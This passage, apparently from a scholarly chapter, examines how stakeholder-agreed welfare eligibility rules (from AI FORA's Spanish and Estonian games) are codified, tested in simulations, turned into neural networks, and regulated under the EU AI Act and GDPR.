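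Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Producing AI*, go further by proposing that citizens help define the problem before design begins and that communities have a right of veto. Their proposal draws on four workshops in Montréal with twenty participants: nine researchers, six people from industry and five advocates from civil society. The plan would move power to affected communities, but it came largely from professionals, and the workshops discussed it without trying it out on a working system. One participant noted that community members can keep attending monthly meetings only if the budget covers childcare and travel, a constraint that applies to any such plan.

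A veto would make the choice of participants even more important. Current benefit recipients might block a system that would help people who have never managed to apply. An elected city council may have good reasons to overrule an advisory body, since it answers to everyone in the city. But a council that overrules its advisers cannot honestly cite their participation as evidence that they agreed.

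## Turning agreed changes into code and running the model again

Players may all agree that families with children should get more help, but one may want to give them extra money for each child and another may want to move them up the queue. Codification, or turning such an agreement into an exact rule, often reveals disagreements that nobody noticed during the game.

### From a sentence to a rule

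Suppose the players make this proposal about the four applicants from the Spanish example. A, B, C and D have need totals of 26, 22, 15 and 12. The budget is 50 and the agency pays the highest totals first, so it supports A and B. C has two children. The team could codify the proposal in eight steps:

1. Record the proposal in the players' own words, with their reasons and any objections.
2. Name the variable. "Families with children" could become the number of children under 18 who live with the applicant. The group then has to decide about a child who lives with each parent in alternate weeks.
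3. Fix the scale and the source. The count might stop at three, and it might come from the population register or from the applicant.
4. Set the weight, here the number of points per child, and any threshold.
5. Check for gaps and contradictions. The Spanish model already scores the number of dependants, so the new rule would count children twice.
6. Run the model with no other change.
7. Show the players who gained and who lost.
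8. Ask whether this is what they wanted, and revise the rule if it isn't.

The size of the weight determines whether the rule changes who gets support. With two points per child, C's total rises to 19, which is still below B's 22, so the same people get support as before. With four points per child, C has 23 and overtakes B. At three and a half, B and C tie, and the published description of the model doesn't specify which of them would go first.

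Even a weight of four can be coded in more than one way. In the Spanish model, an applicant's total sets both their place in the queue and the amount they receive. If the extra points count for both, C receives 23, but if they count only for the queue, C moves ahead of B and still receives 15. Either version could be described as "more help", so the players would have to explain which they meant.

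### Weighted sums and thresholds

The Spanish and Estonian scoring systems are both weighted sums:

*s* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

Each *x* is a fact about the applicant and each *w* is its weight. In the initial Estonian algorithm, one *x* was the number of years worked, with a weight of 1. Another was 1 if the client had a driving licence and 0 if not, with a weight of 3. In the Spanish model, all six categories have a weight of 1.

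A rule that sorts people into three groups also needs two thresholds, *t*₁ and *t*₂. In Estonia, a complete version would be:

- red if *s* < *t*₁
- yellow if *t*₁ ≤ *s* < *t*₂
- green if *s* ≥ *t*₂

The Austrian model has the same form. Its formula turns the sum into a probability that always rises with the sum, so the 66 per cent cutoff is equivalent to a cutoff of about 0.66 on the sum.

Some proposals need an extra variable. If back pain should count only when the job involves lifting, the programmer can add an *x* that is 1 when a person has both back pain and a job that involves lifting, and 0 otherwise. When money or places are limited, the ruleset also needs an order in which people receive them, a way to break ties and an instruction for any money left over.

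### Testing the Estonian scoring table

The initial Estonian scoring table, which Männiste and colleagues print in Ahrweiler and Gilbert's volume, assigns no colour to totals of exactly 10 or 20.

A programmer could close this gap without noticing it. One might write "green if above 20, otherwise yellow if above 10, otherwise red", which makes a client with 20 points yellow and a client with 10 red. Another might write "red if below 10, otherwise yellow if below 20, otherwise green", which makes the client with 20 points green and the client with 10 yellow. Both programs follow the table, yet they would give the same two clients different levels of support.

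The optional bands for work experience also have gaps. Someone who has worked for exactly three years falls between two bands and gets no score. Under the lower thresholds that go with these bands, totals of exactly 5 and exactly 10 again have no colour.

These cases aren't rare. Suppose the players adopt only the bands, and a client speaks at least one language fluently and no more than two besides Estonian. Four bands, five possible language scores, two answers about the driving licence and three levels of education make 120 combinations, and in 20 of them the total is exactly 5 or 10. A team should list all 120 before any workshop, which takes a computer less than a second. That one in six is a share of combinations, and the share among real clients could be higher or lower.

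Listing combinations won't reveal people the table has no row for. A client who left school early has no score for education, and it isn't clear where a vocational qualification belongs.

The table defines only the two ends of the health range, so a consultant has to decide alone what counts as −4. The team could define a few points in between, for instance −3 for someone who needs an adapted workplace and −6 for someone who can no longer do their old job. It would also have to decide whether the consultant, the client or a doctor supplies the information.

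Two clear rules can contradict each other. Players might decide that urgent cases go first and also that families with children go before single adults. The first rule would then put an urgent single adult ahead of a family whose case can wait, while the second would put the family ahead. The program will still produce a queue, but the order may depend on which rule the programmer happened to write first, so the group has to rank the two rules.

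Sabater and colleagues write that the agent-based model ensured that the Spanish rulesets were coherent and complete. Writing a program does force a team to ask many of the right questions, but the rules may still have a gap even if the program runs without an error message. The programmer may have filled the gap by accident, or none of the simulated applicants may have had a case that the rules fail to cover. The team needs separate tests for completeness and consistency.

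### Who makes the choices, and how players can check them

In Estonia the organisers set nearly all the numbers, and in Catalonia the researchers inferred Ruleset 2 from the records of play. The published comparison of the two Spanish rulesets gives applicants' scores but doesn't list the changed rules, so a social worker who had taken part could not use it to check whether the researchers had understood her.

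Players can make this check without reading code. The team could give them one page for each change, with the original proposal at the top, the exact rule below it and a list of everything the programmers had to decide. For the rule about children, the list would include the age limit, shared custody and the double counting of dependants. A player who had asked for "more help for families" could then object that she had also meant grandparents who look after a child.

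Test cases are even more useful. Before the run, the players rank half a dozen applicants in the order they think is right, and then the program ranks the same applicants. If the rankings differ, either the programmer has made a mistake or the players' rule doesn't express what they want. The group should find out which before changing anything.

The team can also check the coded rule against the decisions recorded in the game. It can't expect a perfect match, because players sometimes treated identical profiles differently, but it can ask the players about the mismatches. López, a member of the Spanish team, and her co-authors did a similar analysis, applying machine learning to data from an earlier AI FORA game about unemployment, in which players could agree on the algorithm that assigned jobs. They link to a public code repository, which makes it easier for an outside programmer to inspect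 the work.

### Running a proposal with four applicants

A player who sees that only A and B receive money in the original result might say that the agency should help as many people as possible. One way to code this is to pay the smallest needs first, because doing so always supports the most people in a round. D, C and B then receive support and A doesn't.

Another player might object to leaving A out and suggest a safeguard in which anyone with a total of 25 or more goes first, followed by the others in order of need, smallest first. The table compares the three rules after one round, under the same assumptions as before.

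| | Start | Highest need first (Ruleset 1) | Smallest need first | 25 or more first, then smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 26 | 25 | 29 | 25 |
| B | 22 | 21 | 21 | 27 |
| C | 15 | 17 | 14 | 17 |
| D | 12 | 13 | 11 | 11 |
| **Total need** | **75** | **76** | **75** | **80** |
| Money spent | | 48 | 49 | 38 |

Paying the smallest needs first leaves total need one point lower than Ruleset 1 does, but A is worse off. The safeguard has the worst total of the three, even though it sounds like a sensible compromise. After paying A and D, the agency has 12 left, which isn't enough for C. B gets nothing, so its four categories at 4 all rise at once. The safeguard protects A, but B ends the round with a higher total than A started with. The players would have had trouble predicting this from the wording of the rule.

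The result also depends on the ceiling of 5 for each category. Because A already has three categories at 5, a round without support can add only three points to A's score. Without the ceiling, it would add six, A would reach 32, and paying the smallest needs first would produce a total of 78, worse than under Ruleset 1. The apparent advantage of helping the easier cases therefore comes partly from a scale that stops rising even if A's situation keeps getting worse.

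The results also depend on how long the model runs. Suppose support always lowers an applicant's highest category and the extra worsening falls on the highest one below 4. After three rounds, total need is 71 if the smallest needs come first and 79 under Ruleset 1. By the fourth round, C and D have become self-sufficient and nobody new has applied, so the agency can finally afford to support both A and B. If people with small needs kept applying, A might never receive support.

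### The published Spanish comparison

Sabater and colleagues report scores for twelve applicants before and after one round under each ruleset. Under Ruleset 1, eight scores get worse and four improve. Under Ruleset 2, all twelve improve. They conclude that Ruleset 2 "clearly demonstrates a highly effective intervention".

The table doesn't support this conclusion, because nine of the twelve applicants started with different scores in the two runs. Applicant 2, for example, started at 2 under Ruleset 1 and at 4 under Ruleset 2. The starting scores add up to 29 in one run and 35 in the other. Two applicants under Ruleset 1 started at 1. If 1 is the lowest possible score, as it is for each category in the model, no rule could have improved their scores.

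It's also unclear what the scores measure. They run from 1 to 4, so they can't be applicants' totals, which are never below 6. They may be scores for a single category or averages.

The programmers wrote the model so that support lowers a need score by a point. Chance events aside, applicants improve only if they receive money, so the comparison shows that more of the listed applicants received support in the second run. If payments still equalled applicants' totals, supporting twelve people would have cost at least 96, since anyone who sees a clerk has a total of 8 or more, but the comparison gives no budget for either run. Ruleset 2 may have distributed the money better, or the agency may have had more money or applicants who needed smaller payments.

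Sabater and colleagues present the table as an example. It illustrates how a team could show results to stakeholders, but it can't isolate the effect of the rules.

### What a sound comparison needs

A fair comparison starts both rulesets with the same applicants and scores and gives them the same budget. The team would then repeat it with other groups of applicants, because a rule may do well only when few people have severe needs. The team can draw realistic groups from a synthetic population, which is a set of artificial records.

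The team should also run both rulesets with the same chance events, which in the Spanish model can raise or lower an applicant's need by a point. In the example with four applicants, paying the smallest needs first was better by one point. If the team ran each rule once with separate chance events, that advantage would disappear or reverse in about a third of comparisons. This estimate ignores the limits of the scale.

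Computers generate chance events from a starting number called a seed. Giving both runs the same seed helps, but may not be enough to give each applicant the same chance events in both. If Ruleset 2 sends a different number of people to the clerks, the program uses its random numbers in a different order, and a misfortune that happens to C in one run may happen to D in the other. A safer method is to draw every applicant's chance events for all rounds in advance, store them, and use them in both runs. Then if C falls ill in round 4 under one ruleset, C also falls ill in round 4 under the other.

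A single stored series could still favour one of the rules, as the fixed crop prices in the Mae Salaep simulations might have done, so the team needs many. It can apply several hundred series to both rulesets, calculate the difference in results for each series, and report the average and spread of those differences. Quadrupling the number of runs halves the uncertainty that comes from chance but doesn't reduce the uncertainty in the model's assumptions, so the team should also repeat the comparison with different assumptions, such as a slower rate of deterioration or a higher ceiling.

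If the players have changed several rules at once, the team should also run the model with each change alone. A program could easily run all 16 rulesets possible under the Estonian menu, which would show, for instance, whether the bands for work experience made a difference when the rules also counted health.

The results should show what happened to different groups, not only the total. Players will want to know how many people received nothing, how long applicants waited, what happened to the worst-off person, and whether families or disabled applicants gained or lost. They should choose these measures before they see any results, because afterwards they could easily pick the one that makes their favoured rule look best.

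### When to stop

Ahrweiler and Gilbert describe a loop between game and model that is meant to repeat, but AI FORA has documented only one full cycle of playing the game, coding the changes and running the model again, in Spain. Bicket mentions one stakeholder workshop for the Spanish game, and Sabater and colleagues compare the rulesets after one round. Neither describes players returning to revise Ruleset 2 after seeing its results. The Estonian students changed their algorithm twice, but within one afternoon and without simulating the results.

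One cycle is probably too few. In the example with four applicants, the safeguard for A was a reasonable response to the first result, but it created a new problem for B. The players would need at least one more cycle to discover that problem and another to correct it.

The players could stop once every possible applicant gets exactly one result, they have seen the effects on each group, and another cycle changes hardly any decisions. Another run won't settle a disagreement about values. If two players know exactly what a rule does to A and still disagree about it, the players should vote using the procedure they chose at the start.

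Stopping as soon as the players like a result is risky, because they may have tried many rules and settled on one that happened to work well for these particular applicants. The team can guard against this by keeping some applicants and chance events unused, then running the final ruleset on them once. It should also agree on a maximum number of sessions in advance, because claimants have limited time to take part.

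Companion modellers expect to discard their assumptions after each contact with the field, so they never treat a model as finished. A welfare agency can't work like that, because applicants need to know which rules apply to them, and two people who apply a week apart should receive the same treatment. The agency would do better to settle on one version and set a date for reviewing it.

### One program for the game and the model

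When a researcher scores players by hand and a programmer writes the same rule into a separate model, the two versions may differ without anyone noticing. Using the same code for both would prevent this. In *Gamifying Agent-Based Models in Cormas*, Kupusovic, Zaitsev and colleagues propose such a system for Cormas, a modelling platform that companion modellers developed in the late 1990s. They want any Cormas model to be playable as a game and any game to run as a simulation.

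Their design, presented in 2025, has three layers. In the first, players see the game on a web page and make their moves on a phone. The second records each click, including the player's role and the square they chose. The third applies the rules and tracks the rounds. The test case is Planet-C, a game in which some players send harvesters to gather food on a map of 20 squares while others decide which squares to protect for nesting birds.

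The prototype can collect and transfer players' moves, but Kupusovic and colleagues were still connecting it to the simulation when they published. They also concluded that Cormas should store each behaviour as a separate component that a modeller can swap out. A team designing rules could then replace "highest need first" with "smallest need first" and leave everything else unchanged. However, a mistake in code shared by the game and the model would appear in both, so comparing them would no longer reveal it.

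### Language models as modelling assistants

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, might shorten the wait between a proposal and its simulation. In *Exploring the Potential of Conversational AI Support for Agent-Based Social Simulation Model*, Siebers (2024) tested them on an early stage of the work, designing the model on paper. His script of prompts leads ChatGPT through defining the model's purpose, its agents and how they interact. The chatbot can also play absent stakeholders and argue from their points of view.

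Siebers tried the script on a museum whose architecture adapts to its visitors, and compared the result with a design from an earlier project. He gave ChatGPT only a summary of the topic and its field. He found ChatGPT valuable despite occasional inaccuracies and conversations that went off course. The test covered one case and stopped before any simulation code was written. Siebers also hoped for new ideas, so a difference from the earlier design could be an innovation or a mistake.

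He designed the script to work with the free version of ChatGPT 3.5, and language models have become much better at programming since then. A current one could probably code the Estonian scoring rules in seconds. But the table leaves open which colour a client with exactly 10 points gets, and the language model might choose one without pointing this out. The team could ask it to list such cases before it writes any code, and should still test every combination afterwards. A chatbot playing an absent claimant may help a facilitator prepare questions, but it can't confirm what a real claimant would accept.

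### Language models as agents

Language models can also play the agents in a simulation. Li, Das and Shirado (2025), in *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?*, built such a simulation with five members of a university's emergency team. Over 16 months and five versions, it grew from 100 agents to about 13,000. In the final version, GPT-4.1 chose each agent's destination and wrote its messages to others, while ordinary rules controlled its movement through a stadium.

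The first version simulated how students might misread an official announcement and pass it on online. The emergency team doubted its practical value because nobody could check it against real conversations, some of which take place in private channels. So the researchers and the team switched to simulating an evacuation of the annual graduation ceremony, an event they could watch. The team immediately noticed that the next version lacked features such as aisles, bottlenecks and volunteers who direct the crowd. Li and colleagues found that a simulation that looks wrong can prompt experts to mention things they hadn't thought to explain. A flawed first version of a welfare model could be useful in the same way.

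The experts still missed that earlier versions of the model included students but no families. When the researchers observed the real ceremony in May 2025, more than half of the people there were family or friends, and the worst congestion was where students went to find them. A team codifying welfare rules should likewise watch some real interviews, because the people who know a procedure best may overlook what they see every day.

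The final version reproduced the main patterns of that crowd, which gave the emergency team enough confidence to explore bomb threats and severe weather. But an orderly exit after a ceremony is weak evidence of how frightened people behave. In the severe-weather simulation, opening one more exit cut the time to evacuate 80 per cent of the agents by 23 per cent. The layout of the stadium may explain this result better than anything the language model wrote.

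Li and colleagues also cite concerns that such agents reproduce stereotypes and that their behaviour is hard to explain. Both concerns are serious in welfare. A simulated claimant might miss appointments because the language model associates poverty with unreliability, and the players would then design rules for a stereotype. The team also can't easily compare rulesets with everything else held constant, because an agent may answer the same question differently in two runs or change when the provider updates the model.

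Li and colleagues' division of labour offers a partial solution. A language model could produce applicants' answers to an interviewer, including vague or incomplete ones, while explicit code scores them and decides who gets support. The team could save the answers and run both rulesets on them, but would still need to compare them with what real applicants say.

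## From an agreed ruleset to an AI system

An agency could code Ruleset 2, the rules as changed by the players, directly into an ordinary program. AI FORA used a longer process for its Spanish prototype. In the project's workflow, developers apply Ruleset 2 to a synthetic population of artificial records, train a neural network on the resulting decisions, and test it. Stakeholders then review the network's output.

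Ahrweiler and Gilbert describe the result as a tool that could advise social workers or policymakers on eligibility. They call its recommendations "transparent, traceable, and socially validated" and contrast the tool with systems that repeat historical biases. This description may fit the rules, but the network is a copy of them, and each step of the workflow can make the copy less accurate.

### Making the artificial records

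A simulation with 20 applicants can't show how a rule would affect a city, and real applications contain details about health and debt that an agency can't freely share with researchers. Ahrweiler and Gilbert therefore propose running the old and new rulesets on artificial records to see who would receive services under each.

The records must reflect how household characteristics occur together, as well as match each statistic separately. In a town of 1,000 households, the census might count 400 with children and 300 with low incomes. If a developer treats these characteristics as unrelated, 120 households in the records will have both. But suppose that in a survey of 100 households in the region, 10 have both, 20 have children but not a low income, 10 have a low income but no children, and 60 have neither. The developer can scale the rows and columns of this table in turn until they fit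 the census totals, a technique called iterative proportional fitting. This gives about 176 low-income households with children, so a rule that puts such families first would need nearly 50% more places than the estimate of 120.

With more attributes, some combinations become so rare that a survey misses them. For example, it may include no disabled parents in temporary housing, so the software has to estimate their number from broader patterns.

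The records also have to be consistent with one another, because the number of dependants describes a household and not just one person. Luque Capellas and Wurster report that an opioid simulation Andreas Tolk presented at the 2024 Washington workshop contains 560,000 people in 260,000 households, along with 51,000 workplaces and 200 schools. The simulation combines synthetic data with surveys and administrative records.

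A census does not contain the scores that social workers give for mental health or insecure housing. Developers have to take these from other data or assume them. They also need a population of applicants, who may differ considerably from residents in general. If people with severe debts rarely apply because they are ashamed, a population based on all residents will overstate how many of them the new rule would help.

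### Turning the rules into labels

The program runs Ruleset 2 on each record and stores the decision as a label, such as "support" or "no support". The network later learns to predict the label from the record. This is simple for the Estonian scoring table, in which a client's points alone determine the colour.

The Spanish model is harder to label because support goes to the highest totals first until the money runs out. With a budget of 50, an applicant with a total of 22 receives support if the only person ahead has 26. If a third applicant has 23, the applicant with 22 receives nothing. Two identical records can have opposite labels, and a network that processes one record at a time cannot learn which label applies. If applicants with 22 received support in half of the training examples, the network would learn to give them a 50 per cent chance.

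Developers could avoid this by using the network only to estimate each applicant's need and ordinary code to distribute the money. They could also give the network the budget and the whole queue, but that makes the task much harder to learn and check.

In the summary by Luque Capellas and Wurster, Ahrweiler suggests microsimulation for creating training data with less complexity. A microsimulation usually applies rules to each record separately. It would suit the Estonian table, but a queue for limited money depends on the interactions it leaves out.

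### How the network learns the rule

A neural network consists of units that multiply their inputs by weights, add up the results and apply a nonlinear function to the sum. At first, the weights are arbitrary. The training program compares the network's answers with the labels and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce errors. It often repeats this many thousands of times. Developers hold some records back from training and use them to measure how often the finished network agrees with the ruleset.

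A single unit can reproduce a simple rule, such as one that gives priority to anyone whose six scores in the Spanish model add up to 20 or more. The unit multiplies each score by a weight of 4, adds the results, subtracts 78 and turns the answer into a probability with the same formula as the Austrian model. Scores that add up to 19 give 12 per cent and scores that add up to 20 give 88 per cent, so a cutoff at 50 per cent sorts everyone correctly. More complicated rules, such as one that counts back pain only if a job involves lifting, may need several layers of units.

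Training rarely produces such tidy weights. Suppose it gives accommodation a weight of 4.3 and mental health a weight of 3.5, while the other four categories stay at 4. Two applicants each score 20 in total, including 14 from those four categories.

| | Accommodation | Mental health | Network's probability | Network's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First applicant | 5 | 1 | 95% | Priority |
| Second applicant | 1 | 5 | 45% | No priority |

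Under the agreed rule, both applicants have priority. The network refuses the second and would refuse anyone else with the same scores. An error like this affects people whose problems are mainly psychological, although nobody proposed treating them worse.

### What 97 per cent agreement would mean

If a network agrees with Ruleset 2 in 97 per cent of 10,000 cases, it decides 300 people's cases differently from the rule the players approved. Most of these cases would probably be close to a threshold, where a small error in the weights can change the result.

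Six scores from 1 to 5 can form 15,625 combinations, and 3,192 of them add up to 19 or 20. If every combination were equally common, about 2,040 of the 10,000 people would be this close to the threshold. If all 300 errors were in this group, the network would decide about one in seven of these cases wrongly, despite its high overall agreement.

The overall figure also doesn't show whom the network's errors harm. If only 400 of the 10,000 people qualify, a program that refuses everybody agrees with the ruleset 96 per cent of the time. For each group that the players care about, developers should therefore report separately how many people the network wrongly refuses and how many it wrongly accepts.

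Because there are only 15,625 combinations, developers can test the network on all of them instead of a sample and list every case where its output differs from the correct answer under the rule. This is a much stronger test, but it requires a program that can already compute those answers.

Even perfect agreement between the network's decisions and the rule would show only that the network follows the rule. If the players forgot people who care for a sick neighbour, the network's decisions will never take them into account. To judge whether the decisions are good, stakeholders need to look at the cases themselves, and the agency needs to find out what happens to people after it helps or refuses them.

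In Ahrweiler and Gilbert's final review, stakeholders are asked about the prototype's fairness, legitimacy and practicality. If the network got 3 per cent of cases wrong, reviewers who looked at 20 random cases would probably see no errors. They would learn more from cases near the thresholds and from unusual combinations of needs.

### Is the result transparent and free of historical bias?

Anyone can check a points rule. If the threshold is 20 and an applicant has 18, an official can list the points and the applicant can object that one score is wrong. An official can't explain a decision this way from a network's weights, especially when the network has several layers. The agency could show the applicant the original rule, but in the 300 cases where the network departs from it, that explanation would be false. The agency could prevent this by checking each answer against the coded rule,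 but then it would already have the right answer and wouldn't need the network.

The claim about historical bias has more to support it, since the labels come from Ruleset 2 and not from old decisions.

The way people were treated in the past can still affect the records to which the rule applies. A rule that gives points for a diagnosed illness favours people who have been able to see a doctor. If social workers have tended to underestimate the needs of people who speak little Catalan, any system that uses their scores will tend to do the same. The synthetic population won't reveal the problem if its developers assumed the scores were accurate.

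History also shapes the players' opinions. According to Luque Capellas and Wurster, Ahrweiler told the workshop that some bias would always be present when resources are scarce, and that the aim should be a bias that a culture widely accepts. This is more modest than promising a system without historical bias. It also leaves a problem for minorities, since most people may accept a bias because it doesn't affect them.

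### What a network adds to a written rule

A programmer can write the Estonian scoring table in a few dozen lines of code or put it in a spreadsheet. If the code is correct, it gives the same result as the ruleset in every case. A points table whose weights come from past cases, like the published Austrian equation, is just as easy to read.

| | Coded rule | Points estimated from past cases | Network trained on the rule |
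|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the weights | The group's decisions | Past outcomes | An approximate copy of the group's rule |
| Agreement with Ruleset 2 | Complete if the code is correct | Not the aim | Developers have to measure it |
| How to explain a result | List the points | List the points | Use a separate method of explanation |
| How to change a weight | Edit a number | Replace an estimate with a choice | Create new labels, retrain and test again |

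When the rule is complete and the data are clean, the network seems to add nothing useful. Its defenders could reply that real applications are incomplete and messy, and that no group can foresee every case. A network can still produce an output when a score is missing, and a suitable one can process the text of a letter.

An official can sometimes apply a written rule even when a score is missing. Under the rule with a threshold of 20, an applicant whose five known scores add up to 19 or more will qualify whatever the sixth is, because it is at least 1. Someone with 14 or less can't qualify. The official needs to ask for the missing score only when the other five add up to between 15 and 18. A network could estimate it from similar people, but the applicant's problem might differ from theirs, and the official can usually ask.

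Reading free text is a better reason to use AI. If someone writes that the bailiffs are coming on Friday, a language model can suggest a high score for accommodation and mark the sentence it relied on. An official confirms the score, and the coded rule then applies the weights the players chose. The agency can measure reading errors separately, without letting them change those weights.

A network's answer may be misleading when the rules don't cover a case, because the network produces a result for every record. For example, the Estonian table gives no colour to a client with exactly 10 points, but a network would still produce a result. Nobody agreed to that result, which depends on similar training examples and on details of the training. A coded rule can instead stop and send the case to an official, who records it for the players to discuss at their next session.

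Machine learning could be more helpful earlier, when experienced social workers make consistent decisions but can't say what rule they follow. A model trained on their decisions in the game might identify a possible rule, such as giving high priority to families who have recently moved. The players could then accept the rule, correct it or decide that it reflects a prejudice.

### From criteria to measurements

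An agreed ruleset defines which facts count and how much, but it may not specify how an agency should establish them. For example, "income below €1,000 a month" doesn't specify the period over which to measure income. A freelancer might earn €2,400 in one month and €600 in each of the next two. She qualifies if the agency uses the latest month, but not if it uses the three-month average, which is €1,200.

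Participants at the Washington workshop noted down "robo debt", an Australian scheme that made a similar choice. It estimated people's fortnightly earnings by averaging their annual income, then demanded repayments from many whose earnings had simply been uneven. The scheme would have harmed people even if the benefit rules had been fair.

Records also contain mistakes. If each of six entries has a 2 per cent chance of being wrong, and the mistakes are independent, about 11 per cent of applicants have at least one error in their file. Many of these errors won't affect the decision, but applicants should be able to see and correct the entries before the agency decides. The team could also add errors to the synthetic population and count how many decisions change. More will change if many applicants are near the rule's threshold.

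### Overrides and appeals

A tool that advises social workers needs a policy on when they may ignore its advice. The ruleset might allow them to move someone up the queue but not down, or require a written reason for a move in either direction. If social workers depart from the advice in a tenth of cases, those departures are part of how applicants are actually treated, and a simulation that leaves them out no longer describes the service.

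Overrides can also harm people whom the official never meets. In the Spanish example with a budget of 50, A has a total of 26, B has 22 and C has 15. If an official moves C ahead of B out of sympathy, A and C together use 41, and the remaining 9 isn't enough for B. The official should see who would lose support before confirming the change, and the players could practise this in the game.

An applicant who appeals may dispute a fact, the way the agency applied the rule to it, or the rule itself, and different people may have to decide each kind of dispute. Someone also has to decide whether support continues during the appeal. Because the budget may already have gone to others by the time an appeal succeeds, the agency needs a reserve to pay for successful appeals, which leaves less for the first round. To be able to review a decision, the agency has to keep the data it used and the version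 of the ruleset in force that day.

### Applicants who adapt their answers

The Estonian students worried that clients who understood a transparent algorithm could trick it. How easily depends on the criterion. An agency can check a driving licence or the number of children in a household, but it is hard to disprove a claim of back pain. Adding health to the scoring makes it fairer to people who are ill but also easier to manipulate.

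A penalty deters false answers only if it is large enough relative to the chance of being caught. Suppose a false answer brings support worth €500 and the agency detects one in ten. An applicant interested only in money gains on average from lying if the penalty is less than €4,500, since a 90 per cent chance of gaining €500 offsets a 10 per cent chance of losing €4,500. A penalty that large would be disastrous for someone who made an honest mistake on the form.

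Keeping the rules secret is a poor alternative, because applicants with a good adviser or a friend in the office would learn them anyway, while others couldn't tell when the agency had made a mistake. It makes more sense for the agency to use facts it can check where possible and to accept some false claims where it can't.

Rules can also discourage people from improving their situation. An Estonian client who gets a driving licence gains three points, and if a low score brings more support, she may lose the counselling that was helping her find work. The organisers could look for such effects, which don't involve cheating, in the baseline model.

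The game could also provide some evidence about deception. The organisers could ask clients to answer truthfully in one round, and in another show them the scoring table and reward those who obtain the most support. Comparing the answers of players with the same profile across the two rounds would show which criteria they exaggerate. Players with nothing to lose may lie more readily than real claimants, so where they exaggerate would tell the organisers more than how much.

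### Monitoring and change

A ruleset can become unfair without anyone altering it. If prices rise by 5 per cent a year, an income limit of €1,000 would have to increase to €1,158 after three years to cover people in the same circumstances. The players could tie the limit to a price index from the start. A new law or a sudden rise in evictions is harder to foresee, so the ruleset should state who can reopen it and what will trigger a review.

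In Ahrweiler and Gilbert's volume, Sabater, López and Campdepadrós draw lessons from policy workshops in Spain and call for continuous auditing and lasting arrangements for stakeholder oversight. Erik Johnston and Reeham Mohammed compare such monitoring to an immune system that detects and contains bias as it appears. The comparison is useful for a welfare service in which one office's output becomes another's input, because an error may show up far from its source. But someone still has to decide what counts as an error, since a fall in the number of migrants who receive support could result from discrimination or from fewer of them needing help.

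Each change takes more work with a network than with a coded rule. A programmer can raise an income limit by editing one number, without affecting anything else. Retraining a network adjusts many weights at once and can alter decisions that have nothing to do with income, so the team would have to repeat all its tests.

### Systems that predict outcomes or write answers

The method fits points-based rules better than predictions, because a group can't settle a prediction by agreement. Junquera and Kern (2024) note that employment services often base profiling rules on their experience but seldom test how well the rules predict. Players might wrongly agree that ten years in one job makes a person easy to place, and they could discover the mistake only from records of what happened to such people.

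Even so, a group could set important limits for a predictive model by choosing the outcome to predict, such as 90 days' work within seven months, and which errors are acceptable. Suppose the players think that failing to help someone who will stay unemployed is four times as bad as giving someone an unnecessary course. If *p* is a person's probability of staying unemployed, refusing the course has an expected harm of 4*p*, while offering it has an expected harm of 1 − *p*. Offering it is better when *p* is above 20 per cent. This threshold follows from a judgement that the players can discuss, provided that the model's probabilities are accurate, the course works and there are enough places.

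They could also forbid certain inputs, such as citizenship. This alone may achieve little, because a person's district and first language can reveal much the same information. The agency would need to compare results for citizens and non-citizens, which means keeping citizenship data for testing while withholding it from the model.

An assistant based on a language model has no fixed list of criteria and weights to negotiate. Developers can include the ruleset in its instructions, but they have to test whether it follows them. For these tests, the game can supply realistic applicant profiles with the results that the players agreed on. Each profile could appear in several versions, such as one in fluent official language and one with spelling mistakes, and the assistant should give the same result for each. The players could also specify when the assistant must ask another question, when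 it must pass the case to a person and what it must never promise.

Passing the tests would not prove that the assistant is safe. An assistant that fails in 1 per cent of cases still has about a 5 per cent chance of passing 300 randomly chosen tests. If its failures affect only a small group that the profiles don't include, it could pass any number of tests. It is safer to have the assistant collect information and to leave eligibility decisions to coded rules and officials.

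### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act classes AI as high-risk when public authorities use it to assess eligibility for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. The duties for such systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027. The duties for high-risk AI in regulated products such as machinery apply from 2 August 2028. For older high-risk systems that public authorities already use, the Act as adopted in 2024 set a deadline of 2 August 2030.

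The choice between a coded rule and a network may determine whether the Act applies. The Act defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer how to produce outputs from the inputs it receives. A recital (an explanatory passage at the start of the law) excludes systems that only carry out rules defined entirely by people. A directly coded Ruleset 2 may therefore fall outside the Act, while a network trained to imitate it probably falls inside. An agency that chose the network could take on all the duties for high-risk AI and get a less exact version of its own rules.

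The Act divides duties between the provider, who develops the system or has it developed, and the deployer, who uses it. An agency that builds its own system is both. A good record of the game would contain the proposals, reasons, objections, exact rules and test cases. It would help with some of these duties much more than others.

| Duty | What a record of the game could supply | What the agency or developer would still need |
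|---|---|---|
| Manage risks | Harms and misunderstandings that players noticed | Evidence from the system in use, and measures against the risks |
| Check the quality of the data | The origin of the labels and the reasons for each criterion | Evidence that the artificial records resemble real applicants |
| Document the system | The agreed rules and their earlier versions | The network's design, training and test results |
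| Ensure accuracy | Cases with agreed results | Tests on realistic applications, including faulty ones |
| Provide human oversight | Cases that players wanted a person to decide | Trained staff with the time and authority to disagree |
| Assess the effects on fundamental rights | The groups affected and their concerns | A full assessment before first use, with a way to complain |
| Keep logs | Nothing | Automatic records of the system's operation |
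| Explain individual decisions | Reasons for the criteria in plain language | The main elements of this person's decision and the system's role in it |

The Act doesn't require a game or a vote, but another recital suggests that public bodies could involve representatives of affected groups when they assess effects on fundamental rights. AI FORA's workshops would fit that suggestion well, especially if the record included the objections that the majority rejected.

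Postponing the AI Act's duties doesn't affect the General Data Protection Regulation, which already restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a score can itself be such a decision if others rely on it heavily. The restriction may therefore still apply to a system when an official approves every recommendation without looking at the case.

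The Regulation also gives special protection to health data. Players can agree unanimously that illness should count, as the Estonian students did, but their agreement doesn't give the agency a legal basis for collecting medical information from people who didn't take part.

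## Evidence on what the method achieves

Supporters of the method claim that players learn from it and reach agreement, that the rules improve, and that agencies change what they do. Evidence for one of these claims does little to support the others. A group could learn a lot and still agree on a rule that leaves the worst-off applicants with nothing, and an agency could ignore an excellent rule.

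### Do players learn?

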